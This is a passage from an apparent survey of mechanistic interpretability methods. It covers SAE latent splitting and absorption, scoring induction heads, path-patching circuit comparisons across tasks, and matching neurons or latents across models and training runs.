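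Latents from the same chapter ended up near one another in the graph. This was partly built in, because concentration in a chapter was one of the reasons for keeping a latent. A broad shortlist followed by a strict review is still a good way to grow a set, since a latent left off the shortlist never gets reviewed.

### Splitting: one latent becomes several

A set can stay on its subject and still be incomplete. One reason is splitting, where a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in a dictionary of about a million latents, two in a dictionary of four million, and eleven in a dictionary of 34 million. A complete set from the smallest dictionary would therefore have less than a tenth as many San Francisco latents as one from the largest. Larger dictionaries also add concepts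 that don't come from splitting a latent in a smaller one. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents near their San Francisco latents, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to them.

Concepts that vary along more than one dimension are especially likely to split across several latents. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents in Mistral-7B that responded to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most accounted for only 28 per cent of the total activation on those names, so a search that found only those 12 would miss most of the activation.

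The ring of months shows why. If only one latent may be active at a time, each latent can represent just one direction exactly. Twelve latents spaced evenly round a circle leave errors of up to 26 per cent of the activation's length, and it takes 63 to keep every error below 5 per cent. If two may be active together, three directions are enough to represent every point on the circle. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this and propose an SAE whose units are small groups of directions. In their SAE, two of the eight groups selected for month names accounted for 67 per cent of those eight groups' response to the names.

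### Absorption: a specific latent replaces a general one

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists and seems to work. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent was active on most words that begin with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but inactive on "short", where a separate latent for that word was active instead.

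The specific latent had replaced the general latent in representing that "short" starts with S. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it added a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the specific latent made the model much worse at naming the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

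The SAE's training favors this arrangement because it penalizes total activation. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1 and each has its own latent, reconstructing the word "short" takes two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent that points along their sum reconstructs the word just as well with one activation of √2, or about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped activating where both were present.

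A search by decoder cosine will almost never find such a latent, because 0.12 is barely above chance in a model of that size. A search by activation similarity will also miss it, because the two latents are active on different words. One can find it by collecting inputs that have the property but activate no member of the set, then ablating the latents that are active on those inputs. Chanin and colleagues did this for words that a linear probe classified correctly. They counted a case as absorption only if one latent had a much larger effect than any other and its direction partly overlapped with the probe's, so they probably undercounted. The test has to be run at a layer before the model moves the information to another token, which in Gemma-2-2B meant layer 17 or earlier.

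Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, and there was more of it in wider and sparser ones. It was no less common for frequent letters than for rare ones, so choosing a common property doesn't avoid the problem. Newer training methods reduce absorption. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that lowers the absorption score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.199 to 0.059.

Sometimes the general latent replaces the specific ones, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call absorption. In their model, each member of a family, such as apple or banana, is a shared direction plus a part of its own with squared length α². If k members are present and each active latent costs λ, separate latents cost λk in total. One shared latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

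$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1.0 when two fruits occur together and 0.63 when five do. Above the threshold, the best dictionary has a latent for fruit but none for apples, so a search for apples can return only the fruit latent.

Real dictionaries mix the two arrangements, so Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker prediction about how closely an SAE's directions match a whole family compared with its members. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and took families of nouns from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They chose their measure on 50 families, fixed every step, and then applied it to new families. The correlation with the predicted order was almost as strong on the new families, at −0.61 compared with −0.68 in one layer and −0.91 compared with −0.93 in another. None of 500 sets of families with shuffled members gave a correlation as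 strong. Fixing the steps before testing new families mattered because their first measure, which they had registered in advance, turned out to depend mainly on family size.

### Concepts with no latent of their own

Some members of a family have no latent to find. Templeton and colleagues tested this by checking lists of known concepts one at a time:

1. They gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token.
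2. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it.
3. A person judged whether any description gave the concept as the most important part. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count, but the same phrase with "especially" in place of "such as" just did.

Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, even though the model could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the test would miss a latent that ranked sixth or had a vague description.

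Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that is slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

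A model can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but a search that scores latents one at a time would reject both as too general.

### When to stop

Chanin and colleagues' test for splitting can serve as a stopping rule. They add latents to a sparse probe one at a time and count a latent as part of a split only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. A second latent helped considerably for words beginning with "l", because one latent was active on lowercase letters and the other on capitals, but extra latents made little difference for "n". *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same threshold. Like sparse probes in general, the rule suits someone who is building a detector but stops too early for someone who wants every match.

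When the goal is a complete set, the share of candidates that pass the tests is a better guide. If 18 of 20 pass in the first round, 12 in the second and 3 in the third, the third round is mostly producing false matches. The tests must check for the property of the original seeds, because candidates in a drifting set will keep passing tests based on its latest members.

A researcher can estimate roughly how many latents are missing by comparing two separate searches. For example, suppose a search by decoder cosine confirms 30 latents, a search by activation similarity confirms 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second search found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the right latents, there are 24/0.6 = 40 in total, of which the two searches together have found 36. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same latents, as they do with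 absorption. Before stopping, the researcher should check the inputs that have the property but activate no latent in the set. If no single latent accounts for those inputs, lowering the threshold will only add false matches, and a larger dictionary or a probe is a better next step.

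## Finding attention heads and circuits like a known one

The parts of a circuit usually don't resemble each other. A head that detects a repeated name and a head that copies a name to the output respond to different things and have different effects, so no similarity score will find one by its similarity to the other. To find another circuit like a known one, a researcher needs a template that lists each part's role and which other parts it receives input from.

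### Turning a known head into a score

Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, are the best-studied example. If a text contains "Anna Kovacs" and later "Anna", an induction head attends to "Kovacs" and raises the logit of that token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define these heads by prefix matching (attending to the token that followed the current token earlier in the text) and copying (making the attended token more likely). They measure both on random tokens, since in ordinary text a head might attend to "Kovacs" only because it is a plausible next word.

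The usual prefix-matching score takes L random tokens followed by the same L tokens again. If a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j, the score of a head is

$$I = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L-1} a(i,\; i-L+1)$$

With L = 50, position 75 holds the same token as position 25, so an induction head should attend to position 26. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over the 75 available positions gives position 26 a weight of 1/75, or about 0.013. The average over the second half is 0.014 for that head and 1 for a perfect induction head.

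Recent papers still use the score, but with sequences of different lengths. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 tokens four times. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) repeats 50 tokens twice, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats 1,000 tokens twice. The sequence should begin with the model's start-of-text token. Olsson and colleagues note that without it, some heads that match prefixes in real text get unusually low scores.

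### Heads that look back a fixed distance

At L = 50, the right position is always 49 tokens back. A head that attends 49 tokens back whatever the text contains would therefore get a perfect score without comparing any tokens. Changing L exposes it:

| Head | L = 30 | L = 50 | L = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect induction head | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always attends 49 tokens back | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Spreads attention evenly | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

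A researcher can test each head on repeated sequences of several lengths and keep its lowest score. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts the heads that score above 0.3 at a range of lengths. With 64 tokens repeated once, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 heads above 0.3, while models with a separate output module for copying had 4.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses another control, shuffling the second half, to find components that detect a repeated token. In shuffled text, a duplicate-token head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, and an induction head attends to the token after that copy. A fixed-distance head usually attends to neither. Shuffling can also lower the scores of real induction heads, because some of them match several preceding tokens instead of one.

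### Cut-offs and copying

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that about 3 per cent of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. A score of 0.3 is more than 20 times the score of evenly spread attention at L = 50. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* keeps every head above 0.3, but keeps heads between 0.1 and 0.3 only if they come before the bend in the sorted curve of scores.

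To test whether the high-scoring heads mattered, Crosbie and Shutova gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it whether a new four-letter sequence repeated a pair of letters. Ablating the top 1 per cent of heads lowered accuracy from 91.3 to 59.7 per cent, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it to 85.9 per cent. Blocking only the top heads' attention to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one lowered it to 65.3 per cent, so most of the drop came from losing the behaviour that the score measures.

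They measured only prefix matching, which they acknowledge is only a proxy for the mechanism. Other work suggests that copying should be measured too. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looks for the training examples that strengthen induction heads, and its method did worse when it used only the attention pattern and ignored the head's output.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) checks whether a group of "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are simply induction heads. It counts a head as an induction head only if it is in the top 5 per cent for both prefix matching and copying. Each list contains about 51 of the 1,024 heads, and two unrelated lists of that size would share about 2.6 on average. These two shared 7, which is above chance but a small part of either list.

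### A template of roles

An induction head can't work alone. A head computes its attention from the vectors at two positions, and nothing in the vector for "Kovacs" shows that "Anna" came before it unless an earlier layer has added that information. In the circuit that Olsson and colleagues describe, a previous-token head does this. The template therefore has two roles and a connection:

| Part | Attends to | Effect |
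|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head, in an earlier layer | The token just before | Adds that token's identity to the current position |
| Induction head, in a later layer | The token after an earlier occurrence of the current one | Raises the logit of the attended token |
| Connection | | The later head uses what the earlier head wrote to choose where to attend |

A search scores every head for each role and then tests the connection between pairs in the right order. Olsson and colleagues tested this connection using the model's weights. For each candidate head, they combined the matrices through which earlier heads can influence its attention, giving more weight to heads that attend to the previous token, and took the trace of the result (the sum of its diagonal entries). A large positive trace means the candidate favours positions where the preceding token is the same as the current one.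 In small models with only attention layers, the trace agreed well with the prefix-matching score.

### Tracing outward from a seed

If nobody has a template yet, a researcher can build one by starting from a known component and finding what feeds it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, did this in GPT-2 Medium with path patching, which changes one component's output along only one route:

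1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed prompt with a different answer, saving the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output from the changed prompt. Let the replacement reach only the chosen target, and hold the other heads at their original values.
3. Measure how far the logit of the right answer falls relative to the wrong one. Heads that cause a large fall feed the target.
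4. Make those heads the new targets and repeat.

The first target is the model's output. One task, indirect object identification (IOI), uses sentences in which Matthew and Robert are together and Robert gives a ring to someone, so the answer is "Matthew". The trace first found mover heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. Inhibition heads feed the mover heads and steer their attention away from Robert. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that Robert appears twice and pass this information to the inhibition heads.

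The same procedure works from a seed in the middle of the network. The researcher traces back from the seed to find the components that feed it, and patches the seed's output into each later component to find those it feeds. The researcher can then compare two traces by checking whether each role in one has a counterpart in the other, and whether the counterparts are connected in the same way.

### The same roles in a different architecture

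A template of roles can apply even to models without attention heads. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, looked for an induction circuit in Mamba-130M. Mamba models carry a running state from token to token instead of attending to earlier tokens. Each block also has a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it.

They used random sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B, and placed the two As 8 to 128 tokens apart. For each distance, they ran path patching on 128 sequences. Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10. Replacing the state of any other layer lowered it by at most 2.2.

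Wang and colleagues then patched the input to that state. Patching it at the token after B lowered the logit by 9 to 17, while patching it at B changed almost nothing. Just before the convolution, the positions of A and B both mattered. The convolution therefore combines A and B and stores the pair at the token after B, and the model retrieves it at the second A.

The roles match those in a transformer, where a previous-token head merges the two tokens and an induction head retrieves the result. But the merging happens one position later, which Wang and colleagues call "off-by-one". A search for the merging at B would have found nothing. They saw the same shift in an early look at IOI and don't know why it occurs. They judged the similarity from their interpretation of the two circuits and did not measure it.

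### Following a latent from layer to layer

Path patching needs many runs of the model. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* traces latents using only SAE weights. It takes a latent in the residual stream after one layer and finds the latent with the highest decoder cosine in each of three places: the residual stream before the layer, the output of the layer's attention heads, and the output of its MLP block, which contains its neurons. The cosines suggest where the latent came from:

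| Best match in the previous residual stream | Best match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Already present, then processed by this layer |
| Low | High | New in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unknown |

Repeating this layer by layer gives a flow graph. One of the paper's graphs starts from a latent for particle physics in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. Meaning can drift along a long chain, just as it does with matches of matches. Even with a cosine of 0.9 at every link, latents ten layers apart may have a cosine of only 0.35, so a researcher should check the meanings of the latents along the chain.

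To test the links, the researchers removed the matched earlier latent and checked whether the later one switched off. It switched off much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed one chosen at random from the closest five, so the ranking does reflect causal influence. However, the method misses many causes because, as Droste and colleagues found, a latent often has a low cosine similarity with the latents that activate it.

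The method also requires all the SAEs to work in the same space. The public attention SAEs for Gemma 2 2B use vectors of 2,048 numbers, while those for the residual stream use 2,304, so the researchers had to train their own.

### Do different tasks use the same circuit?

Merullo and colleagues compared the IOI circuit with the one for Colored Objects, a task in which the model is given three objects with their colours and must name the colour of one. They found that both circuits start with duplicate-token and induction heads and end with mover heads. In between, the Colored Objects circuit has "content gatherer" heads instead of inhibition heads. These pass on which object the question is about. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question lowered accuracy to 35 per cent, about the same as guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to random heads had no effect.

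The two circuits shared 25 heads. Another four were only in the IOI circuit and three only in the other, so the overlap was 25/32, or 78 per cent. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so random sets of 29 and 28 heads would share about two, an overlap of 4 per cent. Even if both sets came from the same half of the layers, they would share only about four.

Merullo and colleagues also traced the circuits for two less similar tasks. In one, the model has to give a year later than a given year, and the circuit shared 3 of its 18 components with IOI and 4 with Colored Objects. In the other, the model has to name capital cities, and the circuit shared 4 of its 16 components with each. These overlaps of 17 to 25 per cent are fractions of the less similar task's circuit, not of the two circuits combined. Measured the same way, the Colored Objects circuit shares 89 per cent of its heads (25 of 28) with IOI.

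The best evidence for a shared algorithm came from an intervention on GPT-2 Medium, which originally answered only 49.6 per cent of the Colored Objects questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, which did not help. Merullo and colleagues adjusted the three inhibition heads and one other head to behave as they do in IOI, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

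In larger models, the two tasks share fewer of their most important heads, but the heads' roles remain similar. The top ten heads for each task had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. At least five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still played the same role in both tasks, so searching only for shared heads would miss this similarity.

### Why shared components are not enough

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found the opposite problem, with circuits overlapping heavily between tasks that have little in common. They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each attention head and MLP block, and kept the top 10 per cent. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

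They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average index for circuits from different tasks was 0.56. Two random sets that each contain 10 per cent of a model's components would have an index of about 0.05.

That baseline is too low because the circuits consist largely of MLP blocks, and a model has few of those. Gemma 2 2B has 26, and MLP blocks made up more than 90 per cent of its circuits. Two random sets of 20 blocks from 26 share about 15, which gives an index of 0.63. A fair baseline has to match the circuit's number of each type of component, as Li and Subramani did when they chose random components to ablate.

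Their ablations show that the overlap means little. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the start-of-text token. Such components may be necessary for almost anything the model does.

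Circuits made of individual neurons were more task-specific. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered its score by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's neurons. But the neurons that recurred across a task's prompts typically made up only 4 per cent of the circuit for any one prompt, so they describe the task as a whole poorly. Results were similar for SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B.

Overlap also depends on the method used to estimate effects. For the same task, the circuits found by a second method had an overlap of only 0.23 with those found by the first. This is lower than the overlap between the first method's circuits for different tasks, so overlap figures from different methods are not comparable.

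Two tasks can therefore share components without sharing an algorithm, for several reasons:

- The components may do general work that every task needs.
- A component may represent many features in superposition, with each task using different ones.
- The same components may be connected differently. One task may use A to feed B and B to feed C, while another has A and B each feed C directly.
- A component may be active in both tasks but useful in only one, like the inhibition heads in Colored Objects.

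Even a connection that two circuits share may work slightly differently in each. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits found with different groups of inputs for the same task, which is to continue a repeated sequence. When two circuits shared a connection, the way its importance was spread across token positions was slightly more similar if both circuits came from the same group of inputs. Most circuit searches add up importance across positions, so they would not detect this difference.

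### Recurring patterns in attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces a model's computation on a single prompt. Its nodes are the neurons or latents that contributed to the answer, and its links are estimates of how much each node affected the others. A graph can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group the nodes before comparing graphs.

*ADAG* (2026) groups neurons with similar roles, based on one profile of what activates each neuron and another of what it affects. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions about state capitals, one group represents Dallas and Texas. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling of nodes but ignores their links, layers and positions. Its groups are therefore better for finding nodes about the same subject than nodes with the same role.

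*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares whole circuits. It traces one for each prompt, sorts them into families and picks a representative for each family, which could serve as a template for further searches. The circuits can be described at three levels of detail:

- **Components:** which of GPT-2 Small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks are in the circuit.
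- **Connections:** which of 10,296 possible links it uses.
- **Signals:** which directions in activation space each link uses.

Finer descriptions gave better families, as one would expect if different circuits often use the same components.

Chance overlap is also a problem for these graphs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) makes two graphs for each prompt, one for a truthfulness probe and one for a reasoning probe. On average, the two graphs shared fewer than about 40 latents at any layer. By the final layers, about 250 latents were only in the truthfulness graph and about 460 were only in the reasoning graph. The paper concludes that the two concepts use largely separate circuits with a small common part.

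Even that common part may be due to chance, depending on how many latents the graphs could have included. If 5,000 latents were active on the prompt, random sets of 290 and 500 of them would share about 29, not far below 40. Random sets drawn from a whole dictionary of 100,000 would share only one or two, but an inactive latent can't appear in either graph, so the baseline should use only the latents active on that prompt.

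## Finding the counterpart of a component in another model or training run

So far, the seed and the candidates have nearly always come from the same model. But someone who finds a neuron in one model that responds to years may want to know whether another model has a similar one, either to avoid repeating the search or to check that the first neuron was not an accident of training.

### Why weights do not line up

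Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons, which can be arranged in 4,096! equivalent orders, and two training runs that start from different random weights are unlikely to end with the same one. Neuron 58 in one run is therefore no more likely to resemble neuron 58 in another run than any other neuron in that layer. Comparing input weights does not help either, because each weight applies to one coordinate of the incoming vector, and that coordinate can represent different things in the two models.

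Comparing activations on shared inputs avoids this problem. If both models process the same texts, each neuron produces a list of numbers, one per token, and the 500th number in every list corresponds to the same token. Researchers can then correlate the lists regardless of the order of the neurons.

Early studies of image classifiers compared units by their activations. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained a version of AlexNet four times and matched units across the resulting networks. In the first layer, many units had a nearly perfect counterpart in another network, but for the worst-matched units the best correlation was only about 0.3. Groups of units often spanned similar subspaces in different networks, even though the individual directions differed. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) searched for groups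 of neurons whose activations span the same space, since the next layer can extract the same information from either group. They found little similarity in most convolutional layers.

Decoder directions are an exception to the rule about weights. Two SAEs trained at the same location in the same model reconstruct the same activation vectors, so their decoder directions share a set of axes. The latents come in a different order, but the cosine between any two decoder directions is meaningful. If the SAEs belong to different models, the axes differ and the vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, so the researcher has to compare activations instead.

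Another exception is a model that has been trained further, because its neurons usually keep their positions. For example, the watermark neuron in DenseNet121 survived retraining on chest X-rays.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the models. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest Pearson correlation with any neuron in each of the other four.

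A high correlation does not prove that the other model has a matching neuron. If a signal is spread across a whole layer, almost any mixture of the layer's neurons will correlate with it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a baseline by multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. The rotated layer holds the same information, but each of its entries is a random mixture of neurons. The excess correlation of neuron i is its best correlation with a real neuron minus its best correlation with a mixture, averaged over the other models M:

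$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_{j}\, r_m(i,j) \;-\; \max_{j}\, \bar r_m(i,j)\Big)$$

Here r is the correlation with neuron j of model m, and r̄ is the correlation with the jth mixture. Suppose a neuron's best correlations with neurons in the four models are 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.75, and its best correlations with mixtures are 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15. The averages are 0.75 and 0.20, so the excess is 0.55. If another neuron's best correlations average 0.75 with real neurons and 0.65 with mixtures, its excess is only 0.10, because its best matches are hardly better than random mixtures. The baseline also accounts for chance matches, since it takes the maximum over as many mixtures as there are neurons.

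Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a cut-off they admit has no principled basis. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or about 1.3 per cent, passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.16 per cent.

The universal neurons also tended to have larger weights than other neurons, and to be inactive on more tokens but very active on a few, as one would expect of neurons that detect a single thing. Many responded to one word, to the previous token, to a position in the text or to a topic. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet each had a universal neuron that responded most to the letter itself and less to words beginning with it.

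A search from a single seed neuron can start in the layers at a similar depth in the other model, since that is where a neuron's best match usually was. The choice of training run mattered little. A neuron's best correlation in the most similar of the four models was on average only 0.049 higher than in the least similar one, although the gap was 0.105 for universal neurons. Comparing one seed neuron with every neuron in another of these models takes 98,304 correlations, compared with nearly 10 billion for all pairs of neurons across two models.

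### When universal neurons appear, and whether they matter

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens.

| Training steps | Share with excess above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

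Most universal neurons had appeared by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. More than 80 per cent of them were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90 per cent in the last two layers. These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16 per cent, because Nandan and colleagues judged each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubles the number of universal neurons.

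When Nandan and colleagues ablated the universal neurons, the model's predictions changed substantially, while ablating all the others reportedly changed them very little. If so, GPT-2 Small hardly needs 94 per cent of the neurons in its MLP blocks, which is hard to believe. The effect of ablating the universal neurons was also concentrated in the first layer. A better control would be to ablate an equal number of other neurons from the same layers with similarly large weights, since large weights alone make an ablation more damaging.

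### Mutual nearest neighbours

As with any search, the best match in the other model may not be a true counterpart. Suppose the seed is a neuron for Portuguese text in model A. Model B has no such neuron, but it has one for Spanish text, and so does model A:

| | B1 (Spanish) | B2 (computer code) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (Portuguese, the seed) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A2 (Spanish) | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The best match for A1 is B1, with a fairly high correlation of 0.55, but the best match for B1 in model A is A2. A1 and B1 are therefore not mutual nearest neighbours, and a search that requires a mutual match correctly returns no counterpart for A1. Checking the reverse direction takes only one more search, with B1 as the seed.

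The rule sets no minimum score, so barring ties, it always accepts at least the most similar pair, even if both models are random. It also rejects true counterparts when a model contains near-copies. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 universal neurons in GPT-2 that responded to the token at the start of a text. If model A has five such neurons and model B has one, only one of the five can have a mutual match. A looser rule accepts a pair if each member is among the other's k closest matches.

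### Rosetta neurons across model sizes

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used mutual nearest neighbours to compare models from different families, including Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, with up to about 30 billion parameters. They call the matched neurons Rosetta neurons.

Models from different families often split the same text into different tokens, so their lists of activations do not line up. Dravid and colleagues solve this by splitting the text only where both models have a token boundary. For example, one model might split "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness", and another into "unhappi" and "ness". Both have a boundary after "unhappi", so the shared pieces are "unhappi" and "ness". If a neuron in the first model has activations of 2 on "un" and 4 on "happi", its value for "unhappi" is the average, 3, which can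 be compared with a neuron's activation on "unhappi" in the second model.

The number of Rosetta neurons R grew with the number of neurons N roughly as a power law:

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of language models, and the range was similar for image models. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60 per cent. A randomly chosen neuron from a large model is therefore less likely to have a counterpart than one from a small model.

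Two controls suggest that the matches are real. Untrained networks produced few matches, and their number did not grow systematically with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the other model's text, only about 20 to 100 matches remained at each size. The rule returns that many pairs by chance, and a researcher can use the same shuffle to set a minimum correlation.

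To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues suggest that features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most useful features each get a neuron nearly to themselves, and probably do in any other model trained on similar data. Less useful features share neurons in combinations that differ from model to model. If the usefulness of the rth feature falls as 1/r^β, with β greater than 1, their analysis gives an exponent of 1/β. The measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

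If the explanation is right, Rosetta neurons should also become more selective as models grow, and in Pythia they did. In one test, a Rosetta neuron for JavaScript picked out JavaScript functions from a multi-language collection with an F1 of 0.98. Another neuron that was active on JavaScript but had no counterpart scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. The test compared only two neurons, but it suggests that a seed with a counterpart may also be a better detector.

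Dravid and colleagues warn that Rosetta neurons do not capture everything two models share. Circuits, attention heads and directions spread over many neurons can also have counterparts, which a search of single neurons will miss.

### One-to-one matching of latents

The latents in a dictionary, like the neurons in a layer, can be listed in any order. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling an SAE's latents does not change what it computes, so a fair comparison must treat a shuffled copy as identical. They matched the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one, choosing the pairs that maximised total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching without trying every possibility.

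The best pairing may not give each latent its closest match. Suppose two latents in each dictionary have these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. Both latents get a good match, but a researcher whose seed is A1 would not learn that B1 is even closer. One-to-one pairing can also force a poor match. Li and colleagues describe a case where one network uses six filters to represent faces and another uses five. Five of the six get sensible partners, and the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated filter. For a single seed, it is therefore better to look at the closest matches first and use the one-to-one pairing as a check.

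Paulo and Belrose used this method to show how much a dictionary depends on its training run. The 42 per cent overlap mentioned earlier came from SAEs for Pythia-160M that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30 per cent. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

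Shared starting weights can also make agreement between dictionaries look better than it is. Paulo and Belrose report that Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 all used the same random seed, and they think this probably helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers. Dictionaries with independent starting weights give a better test of whether a latent recurs.

### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

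Gerasimov and colleagues measured how reliably each latent recurs. They took a latent from one of their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries and counted the other dictionaries that contained a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. If X of the N other dictionaries did, the estimated probability of reappearance is

$$\hat p = \frac{X}{N}$$

They called a latent stable if this was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable. The unstable share fell at first with training on more text, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

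Far fewer latents were unstable, 0.3 per cent, when the SAE used an L1 penalty instead of a fixed number of active latents. But at a similar sparsity, the L1 SAE explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the SAE with a fixed number.

Together, the unstable latents occupied much the same part of activation space in every run, even though they did not recur individually. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents captured the unstable latents of a second dictionary almost as well as the second dictionary's own main directions did.

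For example, three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can represent every point in a plane if two may be active at once. So can three latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. If one training run produces the first set and another produces the second, the closest latents across the two runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of only 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, no latent has a counterpart, even though both dictionaries represent the plane perfectly.

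Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the latents they learned for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge it doesn't show that shared subspaces cause every case in a real model.

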